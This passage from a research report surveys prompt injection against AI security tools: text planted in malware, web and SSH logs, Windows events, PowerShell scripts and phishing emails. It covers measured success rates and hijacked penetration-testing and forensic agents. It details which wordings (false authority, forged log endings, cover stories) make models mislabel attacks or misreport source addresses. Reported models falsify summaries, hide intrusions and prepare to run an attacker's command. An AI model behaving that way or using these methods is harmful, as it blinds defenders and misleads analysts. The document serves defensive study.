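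SentinelLABS does not report testing the messages on a model, so it is unknown whether they work. When SentinelLABS published its findings, none of the static engines on VirusTotal, which inspect a file without running it, detected the program. This does not show that the messages work, because such engines mostly compare files with known patterns and do not follow written instructions. Apple's rule matches only this exact file, so even a slightly altered copy would evade it.

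SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to a group of Mac malware aligned with North Korea. Apple's detection name places the program in a family that SentinelLABS already associates with North Korean activity, and a closely related sample also triggers an Apple rule for a second such family. This is reasonable evidence of the program's origin, but it does not establish whether anyone has used this version against a victim. The sample also lacks the settings its operator would supply.

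### What UNC6780 is known to have done

The most direct claim that established criminals use these methods concerns UNC6780 (also known as TeamPCP), the group that sells stolen credentials for AI tools. According to Help Net Security's summary of Mandiant's September 2026 report, the group used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and against security scanners built on language models. Mandiant was called in after the group's attacks in March, so its investigators probably saw evidence that outsiders did not. But the summary omits the injected text, the names of the scanners and whether any scanner gave a wrong answer, so the attempts may not have succeeded.

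Other accounts of the group do not establish when these injections took place. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes how UNC6780 compromised Trivy, a popular scanner for software flaws, and LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. The group stole credentials from the affected systems and made money from them by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs. The report, which draws on Mandiant's investigations, does not mention injection against scanners.

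Zscaler ThreatLabz is confident that UNC6780 was behind the earlier Shai-Hulud waves but less certain about anything after 12 May 2026. That day, the group published the malware's full source code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and offered $1,000 for the largest attack built with it. A copycat could therefore have released the Hades packages in June. Mandiant may attribute those packages to UNC6780 anyway, or it may know of earlier injections that other companies have not described.

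There are hints of earlier attempts to block AI analysis. SentinelLABS mentions that leaked Shai-Hulud code contained a special string intended to stop Anthropic's Claude Code from analysing it. Zscaler ThreatLabz also lists injection against scanners among the techniques that the May release made public, although its comparison of the waves shows none before June. If the leaked code and the published code are the same, UNC6780 was probably making such attempts before the Hades packages appeared.

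The group's best-documented success against a security scanner came in March, when it tampered with the stored copy of Trivy that many automated build systems download. Systems that were not set to use a specific version then installed and ran the attackers' program instead of the scanner. This attack did not involve persuading a model. Text that might make a scanner misjudge one file is a weak method by comparison, though far easier to use.

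### Failed curiosities or an early stage

A security team with a limited budget could reasonably conclude that it has more urgent problems than these texts. Only one discoverer reported testing a text on a model, and that text failed. The only reported success is one paused chat. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in May 2026 that attackers had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities" for getting past the core security of the most advanced models. Mandiant reviewed the intrusions of 2025 and found that the vast majority of successful ones still came from human and systemic failures.

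These assessments are only partly reassuring. Mandiant's covers the year before the Hades packages and Gaslight, and Google's covers the models themselves. Google's analysts also warn that the software connecting models to tools and data can be vulnerable, and the 2026 texts depend on weaknesses in that software. When a model refuses to discuss nuclear weapons, its safety training is working as intended, and the attack succeeds only if the surrounding software then lets the file through.

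The change over twelve months supports Check Point Research's comparison with sandbox evasion. The June 2025 example was a single instruction to the AI, in a program that did not send its stolen data anywhere. By June 2026, text aimed at AI scanners had appeared in packages that stole credentials and in a working Mac implant whose developer had imitated the format of analysis software. Adding such text takes an attacker almost no effort. A comment cannot break the malware, so it is worth including even if it works against only one scanner in a hundred.

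A program that detects a sandbox can run harmlessly until it is outside, so the defender sees nothing suspicious. Planted text, by contrast, stays in the file and can give the malware away, because legitimate developers have no reason to include text telling an AI malware analyst that it has run out of memory. However, attackers can easily reword the text, so a rule that looks for known phrases will miss new versions. They can also test drafts on many of the models that defenders use, since anyone with an account can access them. But they usually cannot copy the defender's own prompts and software, so text that works in testing may fail against the defender's system.

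The known cases are also a biased sample, because researchers write about malicious files that somebody has caught. A file whose text fooled the AI analyst would be marked clean, and might stay unknown until another detector flagged it or a victim traced a break-in back to it. The lack of a confirmed success is therefore only weak evidence that there have been none. It is better evidence that successes are not frequent, because most organisations also use other detection tools, which would eventually have caught some of the files the language model passed.

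Several authors, at least one of them probably working for a state, have planted text addressed to the AI analyst. So far, the evidence that they intended to influence its verdict is much stronger than the evidence that they succeeded. To measure the effect, researchers would have to run the Hades and Gaslight files through typical analysis tools many times, with and without the planted text, and compare the verdicts.

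## The first demonstrations of instructions hidden in logs, 2025

Text in a log can reach a model during ordinary monitoring, unlike text planted in malware, which reaches one only if somebody examines the file. In 2025, researchers showed that instructions in web requests, failed logins and scripts could make a model misreport the records it was summarising. Criminals tried something similar, using phishing emails rather than logs.

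### How a stranger's text gets from a request to the model

The text must pass through recording, parsing, storage, selection and prompt construction, and it can be lost or damaged at any of these five steps.

Recording is usually the easiest step for the attacker, because security products log even the requests they block. SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* covers an August 2026 demonstration that relied on records of blocked requests. The attack can still fail if the program that writes the log leaves out or shortens the field containing the instruction. PointGuard AI describes a flaw in OpenClaw, an AI agent, that let outsiders plant text in its logs through request headers, the labelled lines (such as the user agent) that accompany a web request. The patch cleans and shortens these values. The length limit has to be tight to be useful, since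 an instruction to misreport an address may take only about a hundred characters.

The SIEM then parses the record into fields and often normalises them, rewriting them in a common format so that records from different products can be compared. If it reduces the user agent to "Chrome on Windows", the attacker's instruction disappears. But many systems also keep the original line because investigators need it, and if the software gives the model that line, the model still receives the instruction.

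Storage costs money, so security teams may discard routine records, keep only a sample, or merge repeated events into one entry with a count. Ordinary page requests are among the first records they would drop. An attacker can send many requests to make it more likely that one is kept, but this also makes the attacker easier to notice.

Which log records the model reads depends on how the security team uses it. If it sees only alerts, the attacker's record must first set off a detection rule, and one failed login rarely does. The record therefore has to look suspicious enough to trigger the rule but harmless to the model. If an analyst asks the model questions instead, a search step chooses the records. The search may return everything in a small batch, but in a day's logs from a large organisation the attacker's record is one of millions and may not be selected.

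Finally, the software combines the selected records with the operator's instructions and leaves out whatever does not fit. Whether the model will follow an instruction it finds in a log matters only at this point. A demonstration that gives a prepared record directly to a model tests this last step and assumes the record would have made it through the earlier ones.

### Three summaries with a false source

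Tom Neaves, a consultant at the security company Trustwave's research team, SpiderLabs, published two demonstrations in September 2025 and held back a third until 2026. All three appear in *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, from LevelBlue, which now owns Trustwave. In each, a model fetched log records from a database. Its system prompt described it as a helper for security analysts and told it to summarise what it was given.

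In the first record, from a web server log, Neaves put an instruction in the user agent for the model to replace the true source IP address with another and not mention the change. The model's summary gave the false address. He got the same result by putting the instruction in the requested URL, which anyone can do from an ordinary browser.

In the second demonstration, he used a different model and SSH, a common way of logging in to remote machines. He tried to log in with a username that contained the instruction. The login failed, the server recorded the attempt, and the model again reported the false address.

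The third case imitated an internal network in which many Windows machines send their events to a SIEM. Windows records each failed login as event 4625, with the username and domain that the person typed. Neaves had read that usernames could have at most 20 characters, which would have left little room for instructions, but Windows recorded all 30 characters of a test username. He then put 120 characters in each field, and the event showed all 240. He used both fields to tell a third model to change the name and address of the machine behind the login, so that a payroll computer appeared responsible.

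The model did so. It also reported that the login had specified no domain, although the domain field held half of the attacker's text. It then recommended checking whether the Administrator account was in use on "this workstation" and reviewing the false address for signs of compromise. An analyst who followed that advice would have investigated the wrong computer. None of the summaries contained the injected text, so someone who read only the summary would have had no hint of tampering.

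Neaves did not need a valid login for any of this. A public web server accepts requests from anyone, and a failed SSH login works as well as a successful one. The Windows case is somewhat harder, because organisations don't normally expose the file-sharing service he used to the internet. An attacker would usually need access to the internal network first, though not an account.

In its 2026 account of the withheld case, LevelBlue named Microsoft as the vendor it had contacted. Neaves had asked whether the company had overlooked the missing length limit. Microsoft's security response centre judged that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. The decision concerned two fields in a Windows log, so it does not show how any Microsoft AI product handles injected text. It is also defensible, because cutting usernames short would remove evidence of other attacks.

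These demonstrations establish little more than that the attack is possible. Neaves removed the models' names, shows one response for each record, and doesn't report how many attempts he made or whether any failed. Events from all three systems carry the time 13:37:00, an old hackers' joke, so he probably wrote or edited the records for display. Each prompt also contained only one event. A model summarising hundreds might overlook the instruction, or give it more weight because it stands out.

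### The same route through a Google product

Researchers at the security company Tenable had already found the weakness in a commercial product, Google's Gemini Cloud Assist. It helps Google's cloud customers run their systems, and it can explain log entries. *Read Between The Logs*, a conference talk given on 1 July 2025, described how an attacker could plant instructions in those entries.

Tenable tested this on a mock victim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection*. The researchers sent a request, with their text in the user agent, to a small program running in the victim's cloud account. Tenable's *The Trifecta* explains that Google's service logged the request and Cloud Assist later summarised the entry. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers got Gemini to show the user a link to a phishing page, and that Google has since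 patched the flaw.

According to Tenable's advisory (2025), any question that made Gemini look through the logs could trigger the attack, such as one about the most recent run of a cloud program. The victim did not have to pick out the poisoned entry. The user had to open a section called "Additional prompt details" to see the attacker's text, which the answer did not display.

Tenable's demonstration is better evidence than the SpiderLabs examples of how text in logs reaches a model, because the text passed through a real logging service and a vendor's own software selected it and built the prompt. However, Cloud Assist is mainly a tool for people who run cloud systems, and the demonstration planted a link in an explanation rather than trying to get an intrusion classified as harmless.

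### A script that asked the model to ignore a password stealer

The incident-response company Sygnia tried to hide an attack tool. The best available description is in *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026), conference slides that cite Sygnia's work as a precedent. The attack used PowerShell, Windows' scripting language. Windows can log the text of the scripts it runs, and XDR software may collect that text and have a model summarise it.

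Sygnia's script downloaded Mimikatz, a program for stealing Windows passwords. Comments below the download command presented the task as a "red team" exercise, in which hired testers play the attacker. They included instructions for the model to write a summary that left out the obvious signs of Mimikatz, and a statement that the analyst would see the raw log next to the summary. That statement may have been meant to make the omission seem harmless, since nobody would be relying on the summary alone.

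According to Nakajima, Sygnia reported that the AI summary ignored the malicious activity. His slides do not name the XDR product or the model, or give the number of attempts, so this is another single case. Unlike in the SpiderLabs demonstrations, the attacker must already be able to run scripts on the victim's machine, and by then other defences have had a chance to detect him. The script also contained "mimikatz" in plain text, in both the download command and the comments, so a simple rule that searches for that word would have found it regardless of the summary. The danger is greatest where an analyst closes such an alert because the summary makes it look routine.

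### Phishing mail that an employee reports

Many organisations ask employees to report suspicious emails to the security team, which may use a language model to sort them. An attacker can reach a model much more easily through a reported email than through a log. An email can hold thousands of words, and most emails use HTML, which lets the sender hide text from people by making it tiny or matching it to the background colour. When an employee reports the email, the triage tool receives it intact.

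Criminals have tried hiding instructions in phishing emails to get past AI scanners. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice sent on 6 September 2025, which the email-security company StrongestLayer discovered. The email contained hidden instructions for any language model reading it to classify the message as benign, along with a ready-made description of it as a routine invoice from a business partner. It also included irrelevant remarks in several languages, probably to confuse scanners that check a message's language. Sublime Security's *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* reports another phishing email with hidden text for AI scanners, which also included a fake earlier conversation to make the message look like normal business.

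In a third case, a phishing email that imitated Gmail contained a hidden passage asking for multi-level reasoning and ten different perspectives. Red Hot Cyber suggests that this could distract a model from the signs of phishing and delay or corrupt the tickets that depend on its classification. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* says the text specifically targets SOC workflows. The passage might also be left over from a prompt the attacker used to write the email. Neither outlet reports testing it on a triage tool.

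By 2026, some attackers no longer put commands in their hidden text. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* describes a fake notice about cloud storage that contains hidden marketing copy, meant to make a model classify the whole message as ordinary advertising. Other messages hid a love story. Sublime calls this prompt injection, but it works more like the game strings that fooled Cylance's antivirus product. A filter that looks for commands would miss it, while one that looks for hidden text would catch some of it but also flag legitimate newsletters, which often hide a line of preview text.

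The method takes so little effort that it became popular before anyone had shown that it works. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, a Sublime researcher says he saw a few dozen distinct examples in one week. He says "We did not see it work", but he can imagine circumstances in which it would.

Forcepoint's *HTML payload hijacks email summarizer* describes a small controlled test. The company's researchers sent an email with invisible text that, according to ReversingLabs, told an AI summariser to ignore the visible message and summarise the hidden one. The attacker's version appeared as the summary in Outlook. Forcepoint notes that it used one message and one model, with ten trials of the poisoned email and ten of a harmless one, and that it did not test the invisible formatting and the instruction separately. The target was also a summariser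 for ordinary users. A tool built to judge suspicious mail might be harder to fool because it is designed to allow for a dishonest sender.

### Why a false detail can do more harm than a missing alert

A false detail in a model's summary makes defenders act on wrong information, whereas a suppressed alert leaves them inactive but no worse informed than before the attack. If the summary names the wrong address, an analyst may block it and close the case while the real attacker stays connected. The blocked address could belong to a supplier or another hospital. If the summary wrongly names the payroll computer, a small night team may take it off the network and spend hours examining it.

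The error can also spread when analysts copy addresses and machine names into tickets, search older logs for them and pass them to other organisations. A search for the false address finds no earlier activity, which seems to confirm that the incident was minor. Nakajima produced a similar effect with an investigation agent, which labelled a legitimate browser-update task malicious and made up reasons for its verdict. Having an explanation to agree with may make an analyst less inclined to check.

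A false summary can do more damage if nobody checks the original log. SCYTHE, which sells attack-simulation software, claims without giving data that analysts increasingly ask a tool whether anything suspicious happened and treat its reply as the answer. Analysts who work this way would not catch a false summary.

Even so, an analyst who checks can find a false detail more easily than a missing alert, because the summary doesn't match the record, while a suppressed alert may leave nothing on the screen to compare. Most SIEM screens show the source address in its own field, copied from the log without using a model, so an analyst who compared that field with the summary would have noticed Neaves's altered addresses.

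### The gap between these tests and a working SOC

A production tool might resist the SpiderLabs instructions because its parser discards them, its search never selects them, or its vendor has trained the model to ignore them or added a filter. It might also be more vulnerable than the tests suggest, since an attacker can send hundreds of differently worded requests and needs only one to succeed. Neither Neaves nor Sygnia offers a way to tell which effect is larger. None of the 2025 accounts describes a real intrusion that a log injection helped hide, although a successful injection would be hard to notice.

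In 2026, Pandey and Bhujang ran repeated trials to measure how often current models follow instructions hidden in logs once the text reaches them. Testing whether the text gets that far requires a different experiment. Seymour, who works at the software company Salesforce, catalogued which attacker-written fields are kept when logs enter a production SIEM, then tested whether text in each of those fields reached the connected agents and changed their conclusions. The abstract of his 2026 poster gives no figures for these results.

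## How often hidden instructions change a triage label or a summary: the experiments of 2026

The 2025 demonstrations each recorded a single success, which isn't enough to estimate how often an attack works. In 2026, several researchers repeated attacks and counted the failures too. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the task and the wording of the injected text. Most of these tests left out the steps that record and parse the text before it reaches the model.

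### Four kinds of text against one small model

Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 log entries for each task, 120 malicious and 80 harmless. They took the field names and attack scenarios from two public datasets for testing intrusion detection and used a program to fill in the content from templates. Some malicious entries recorded break-in attempts, such as SQL injection or passwords stolen from one site and tried on another. Others recorded scanning, or data smuggled out in DNS queries, the lookups that turn a site's name into an address. The researchers injected text into one randomly chosen attacker-written field in each malicious entry and left the harmless entries unchanged.

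The model was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, set to vary its answers as little as possible. It read one entry at a time and labelled the event, summarised it or recommended a response. Four kinds of injected text, three tasks and four levels of defence made 48 conditions. The table gives the rates at the lowest level of defence, where the model received the fields as plain text and the system prompt only assigned it a role. The stronger defences, which a later section covers, lowered the average rate, but not to zero.

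| Injected text | Attacks labelled benign | Corrupted summaries | Advice to take no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Forged structure | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Orders disguised as encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 120 attacks per condition, the main rates have a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points. The difference between 34% and 39% could therefore easily be due to chance, but the difference between 17% and 68% is too large to be explained that way.

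Direct overrides, which order the model to disregard its earlier instructions, did not change a single label. Pandey and Bhujang think this is because safety training targets that well-known wording. Their simulated analyst, built from the results of earlier research, had predicted that direct overrides would suppress 92% of attacks. Rates measured on older models are evidently a poor guide to newer ones. A security team that tests its tool only with the best-known phrase would get a reassuring result without testing for false authority, which hid two attacks in three.

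The 0% for disguised orders comes from an ordinary instruction with a prefix that made it look encoded, so it is not evidence about instructions that a model would have to decode.

Pandey and Bhujang do not report a run without injected text, which would have shown how many attacks GPT-4o mini mislabels anyway. When the injected text was a direct override, the model labelled none of the 120 attacks benign, so it could apparently recognise them, and the false claims of authority probably account for most of the 68%. However, a clumsy override might make an entry look more suspicious than it would with no injected text.

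GPT-4o mini is also weak at triage when nobody is attacking it. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on 100 alerts, half of them real threats. Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged 96 correctly. GPT-4o mini judged 75 correctly, and 18 of its 25 mistakes were harmless alerts it took for threats. So false authority changed the verdicts of a model that tends to be too suspicious. A better model might resist more often, but this experiment cannot show how much more often.

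### Why forged structure ruins summaries

On average, injected text corrupted 38% of summaries, compared with 21% of both labels and recommendations. The difference was mainly due to forged structure. False authority worked less well on summaries than on labels.

A likely reason is that the two kinds of text affect different decisions. Labelling an event means deciding whether it is harmless, and a claim that an administrator has approved the event bears directly on that decision. Writing a summary also means deciding what to mention, what to leave out and how certain to sound. Text that imitates the end of the log, followed by a finished verdict, settles all of these decisions. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model treats the fake ending as a sign of how the data is organised and writes its summary to match the verdict. In their example, the entry contained an obvious SQL injection,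 but the summary described routine application traffic.

The measure for summaries is also broader than the one for labels. An attack on a label succeeds only if the model changes its answer to "benign". A summary counts as corrupted if it accepts the injected instruction, omits the attack or describes the activity as harmless when the log shows otherwise. The broader definition will catch more failures, but it probably does not explain most of the gap between 17% and 96%, because direct overrides corrupted only 7% of summaries under the same definition.

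Organisations may try to detect such attacks by watching for an unusual number of benign verdicts. Pandey and Bhujang recorded corruption in 96% of summaries under forged structure, but an explicit benign label in 0%, so a monitor that looked only for that label would have missed nearly all the corrupted summaries. Their example summary does include the phrase "has been classified as benign", so they may have counted only formal verdicts. Searching for the word "benign" would catch summaries like that one, but would miss any that omit the attack or describe it mildly. To find those, the monitor would have to compare the summary with the alert, for instance by checking that a summary of an SQL injection alert mentions SQL injection.

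A label can also be wrong when the summary is right. Wolf Solutions' *The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool*, an informal blog test, gave eight log events with injected text to small models run locally. One model correctly named an exploit and explained how it would steal a system file, but rated the event as informational with 95% confidence. An analyst whose queue hides informational events would not see that description.

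The blog's results only weakly support its title. A model with 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, fell for all eight injections, while a much smaller one recognised two. But a newer model with 9 billion parameters recognised four, more than any other in the test. Another model gave different verdicts on the same event in two runs, which makes any ranking based on eight events unreliable. False claims of authority worked on nearly every model that could produce usable output, which agrees with the far larger test by Pandey and Bhujang.

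### One poisoned entry among ten, or among a hundred

Pandey and Bhujang gave the model every entry directly. In June 2026, Emerging Evaluations Project instead tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search step picks entries from a store of logs. It used five small open models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3 Mini. The analyst asked for signs of two kinds of attack in the last 24 hours. The injected text, placed in a user agent, was meant to get the attacker's email address into the summary.

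The store held 10, 50 or 100 log entries. The attacker's text appeared in a single entry, in several copies, or in one entry disguised with the vocabulary of security alerts. This gave nine conditions, and each model ran 50 times in each. The attack succeeded in 362 of the 2,250 runs, or 16.1%. The rates varied widely, so this average depends on the mix of conditions and is a poor estimate for any particular tool.

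| Attacker's text | 10 entries | 50 entries | 100 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entry | 60.4% | 0% (always retrieved) | 0% (never retrieved) |
| Several copies | 13.6% | 14.0% | 1.2% (always retrieved) |
| One disguised entry | 55.6% | 0% (never retrieved) | 0% (always retrieved) |

The injection failed every time at both 50 and 100 entries, but for different reasons. With one poisoned entry among 50, the model always received the text and never followed the instruction. When there were 100 entries, the search never passed the poisoned one to the model, so that result does not show whether the model would have followed the instruction. The drop from 60.4% to 0% between 10 and 50 entries is therefore better evidence that surrounding records can weaken an injection.

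Relying on this effect would be risky. The number of logs does not easily explain why the search missed the disguised entry among 50 logs but found it every time among 100. Wherever Emerging Evaluations Project reports how often the search found the text, the rate is either 0% or 100%. This suggests that the runs in each condition used much the same logs. If so, the 2,250 runs contain far fewer than 2,250 independent tests of the search.

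Other research also gives little reason to expect that a large volume of text will protect against injection. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested eight models on long documents in which the injected text was only a small part, and found that attacks remained effective at the beginning, middle and end. The search step isn't a dependable barrier either, since *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* evaluated several defences and found them insufficient to stop malicious text from being retrieved.

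Some systems pass the whole log to the model, with no search step that could miss the attacker's line. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) split long logs into consecutive chunks that fit within a model's 128,000-token limit and gave the model every chunk. A tool built this way would give the model the injection too, though surrounded by many other records.

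Emerging Evaluations Project points out that a batch may contain only a few log entries on a quiet night, in a small organisation, or after an analyst has filtered the logs for suspicious events. Filtering for failed logins, for example, removes most of the harmless records but keeps the attacker's, because an attacker can fail a login deliberately.

Among 10 entries, several copies of the hidden instruction worked much less often than one, perhaps because the models treated the repetition as noise. Among 50 entries, several copies worked in 14.0% of runs, while a single copy never worked. Most of those successes came from Mistral 7B, which followed the instruction in 44% of its runs.

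Differences between models were just as large in the small batches. With a single poisoned entry among 10, Qwen 2.5 7B followed the instruction in every run and Mistral 7B in 90%, while the other three averaged about 37%. Phi-3 Mini was the most resistant across all nine conditions, at 2.4%. Emerging Evaluations Project warns against choosing a model on this basis, because one that ignores the attacker may be bad at following instructions in general, including the analyst's.

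This attack was also easier for an analyst to notice than suppression would be. The summaries that Emerging Evaluations Project prints from successful attacks still reported a critical anomaly, which an analyst would have investigated. The 60.4% and Pandey and Bhujang's 68% therefore do not estimate the same risk.

### Hiding five events

A real intrusion usually leaves several records, so an attacker who hides four of five may still be caught through the fifth. Suppose a tool labels five events separately and false authority suppresses each with a probability of 68%, as in Pandey and Bhujang's undefended test. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker would hide an average of 3.4 events per intrusion and all five in about 15% of intrusions (0.68⁵). The analyst would see at least one event in the other 85%.

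The five outcomes are probably not independent, because the same model processes all five events with the same prompt. Wording that works on one event will probably work on the others. In the extreme case, where the text works on either all five events or none, the chance of hiding the whole intrusion is 68%.

Dependence can also help the defender. Pandey and Bhujang's 68% combines several kinds of attack, and the injected text may work better on some than on others. If there were six kinds in equal numbers, and the text always worked on four and never on the other two, the average success rate would be 67%, close to the measured rate. An intrusion that included either of the two resistant kinds would then always leave a visible event.

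The attacker may also be able to write in only some of the five records. If he gets past the web server into the database, the record showing that the database sent an unusual amount of data may contain no text he chose, so the model would judge that event without interference.

The calculation is different for a summary because one text covers all five events. If the summary describes the batch as routine traffic, the analyst misses all five, and the attacker may need to inject text into only one. For instance, a forged end of the log could lead the model to disregard whatever follows it. This is an inference, because Pandey and Bhujang had the model summarise one entry at a time, so their 96% does not apply to a batch. The results for 10 entries show that a single line can influence the summary of a batch, but that line added a false contact and did not have to hide the other nine entries.

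### Newer models and attackers who try again

Newer models do better on general tests of prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. For Terra and Luna, the other variants of GPT-5.6, the rates were 30.4% and 43.9%. A SOC that chooses a smaller model to save money on thousands of alerts may therefore be more vulnerable to prompt injection. Repeated attempts also helped attackers considerably, since a single attempt against Sol succeeded only 3.1% of the time.

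A test on security logs in the same month gave much higher rates than that benchmark, which was not about security logs. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, attacked three production models using 12,847 log entries, a fifth of which contained injected text. Under baseline conditions, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most. These rates combine attacks with four aims: concealing activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking over the output. The success rate for hiding an intrusion alone might therefore be higher or lower than the average.

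Karanjai and colleagues also split an instruction across different log entries, so that the model had to read the entries together to get all of it. This attack worked 76.4% of the time. A test like Pandey and Bhujang's, which shows the model one entry at a time, cannot detect this weakness.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports the most informative test of a current model on alerts. Canale simulated a company of 200 people with systems modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own. Software combined suspicious events into alerts, and a language model could close an alert by classifying it as benign with enough confidence. Canale used Gemini 4 and the smaller, cheaper Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, and instructed both to treat every field as untrusted data.

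He first measured what the models did without injected text. They correctly closed about 90% of the false alarms, but Gemini 4 also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, and flash-lite closed 31. Some attacks stayed visible because they had set off other alerts that remained open. However, Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks, and flash-lite did so for 17. Ordinary misjudgement can thus hide a large share of attacks, and without this baseline an experimenter may blame the injection for errors the model would have made anyway.

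Fixed instructions had almost no effect in Canale's tests, which used commands to classify the event as benign, orders to disregard earlier instructions and a fake tool call. He compared the same attacks with and without this text and found that it caused flash-lite to close one attack and Gemini 4 to close none. His results may differ from the 83.4% reported by Karanjai and colleagues partly because of his warning about untrusted fields, and partly because the models and the definition of success were different.

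Canale then let a second model write the attacker's text, see whether the alert closed, and try again. The attacker could use only fields it controlled, such as a program's file path, its command line or the stated reason for an access request. Flash-lite had closed 19 of the 46 attacks in this test on its own. The attacker got it to close 22% of the remaining 27 at the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 had closed 4 of 28 on its own. The attacker got it to close 17% of the remaining 24 at the first attempt and no more in three further attempts. That 17% is only about four attacks, so the true rate could be considerably lower or higher.

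The texts that worked were cover stories that presented the attack as an approved repair or a routine health check, or cited a ticket number. This fits Pandey and Bhujang's finding that false authority is the most effective way to change a label, but Canale's stories did not have to address the model. Honest engineers also write ticket numbers and reasons into these fields, and analysts want the model to take them into account. Instructing the model to treat the fields as data therefore does little to stop it from relying on false information in them. *ALIBI* (2026) describes the same weakness in malware analysis, where a coherent story about a legitimate security program leads the model to the wrong conclusion without contradicting its instructions.

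A real attacker would have advantages and disadvantages compared with Canale's attacker. He rarely learns whether an alert has closed, although he may guess that it has if nobody cuts off his access. To choose a command line or file path, he must already be able to run programs inside the organisation, unlike the outsider in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment. But he may have weeks to prepare and rehearse.

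### What happens in production

Like Canale, Pandey and Bhujang generated their logs. They expect that the parsing errors and vendor-specific formats of production records could make injection harder or easier. For example, an unusual format might make a forged ending look more natural.

Two researchers at large software companies presented work closer to practice at DEF CON 34. Sophena Wilson of Microsoft built a representative triage agent and altered one piece of evidence in each trial. In *The Weight of Evidence*, she reports that a single field written by an attacker can change the verdict while the agent's reasoning stays coherent, so the wrong verdict looks well reasoned. She advises teams to monitor the cases an agent closes silently before the ones it escalates.

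Seymour's study at Salesforce is the most directly relevant to production systems, because it used a working SIEM. He also set out to establish which of the feared effects are realistic. However, his abstract gives no success rates, so it does not show whether the high rates from laboratory tests hold in a production system.

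## Security agents that can act: demonstrations from 2025 to 2026

A security assistant that misreads a log gives its analyst bad advice, whereas a security agent may act on the same mistake before anyone sees it. An agent's model still only produces text, but that text can include a tool call, which names a tool and the values to run it with. The surrounding software runs the tool, adds the result to the model's context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished.

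The agent's tools run with permissions that the owner granted for security work, so an attacker who can influence the next tool call doesn't have to steal an administrator's password. The resulting command comes from an approved account, so it doesn't look like a break-in. The attacker also gets several chances, because the agent keeps fetching evidence and any of it may contain text the attacker wrote.

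### A testing tool hijacked by its target

A penetration test is an authorised attack on an organisation's systems, meant to find weaknesses before criminals do. Cybersecurity AI (CAI) is a framework for agents that carry out these tests by connecting to a server, looking for flaws and running commands to exploit them. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (August 2025) showed in *Cybersecurity AI* that a server being tested could take over the agent. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which develops CAI. Rynning, at Oracle, had found and reported the weakness.

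In their main example, the agent first asked a web server for its headers and got an ordinary reply. It then fetched the page, which contained text formatted as a note to the system, describing a purported vulnerability in the page and giving an encoded command to exploit it. The agent reported finding a vulnerability, decoded the command and prepared to run it. The command would have given the server's owner control of the tester's machine. The researchers intercepted the command at that point, less than 20 seconds after the agent first contacted the server.

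CAI had labelled the page as data. The researchers think the label led the model to trust the content, but they report no comparison without the label. The label may instead have had too little effect. The agent's task is a more obvious explanation. Its instructions were to exploit flaws automatically if possible, and in a penetration test an odd command on a web page can be real evidence of a flaw. The agent was right to examine the command but should not have run it on its own machine.

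Another version made the agent send the server its environment variables, which are settings that often include credentials. The data included an API key, which lets a program use a paid service. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning point out that someone running a decoy server could collect such keys from many security teams.

The researchers tried 14 versions of the attack ten times each against unprotected agents, and 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) succeeded. They also claim 100% success because every version worked at least once, but the lower figure better reflects how often an attack works. The least successful version, which hid instructions in comments, worked seven times out of ten.

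The paper does not name the model behind the agent, so the rate applies to CAI as of August 2025, not to any particular model. It also covers only one framework, though its conclusions extend to security agents in general. An agent told to investigate might be less likely to run a stranger's command than one told to exploit. However, SOC agents do contact attackers' servers, for instance to check a link in a reported phishing email, and the attacker controls what those servers send back.

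### A forensic agent that could reach every machine

Nakajima, who works on incident response at the Japanese company NTT DATA, presented attacks on an investigation agent at the Black Hat Asia conference in 2026. He used MCP to connect the agent to Velociraptor, a tool for collecting evidence from an organisation's machines. Velociraptor can also run commands on those machines with high privileges. In his scenario, an attacker had already broken into one Windows machine, and an analyst asked the agent to examine it. The demonstrations used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that a security team can run on its own hardware to keep sensitive evidence inside the organisation.

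The attacker's text was in a scheduled task, an entry that makes Windows run a program at set times. Investigators have good reason to check these tasks because attackers often create them to restart their malware. The text began with a fake ending to Velociraptor's reply, followed by a fake order from an administrator.

One of Nakajima's three aims with this method was to hide the intrusion, so the text made the agent report that it had found no threat. This also worked when the agent investigated suspicious network traffic. The agent looked up more information about the connection and received the text from the attacker's web server. Another aim was to mislead the analyst, so the text made the agent blame the browser-update task mentioned earlier.

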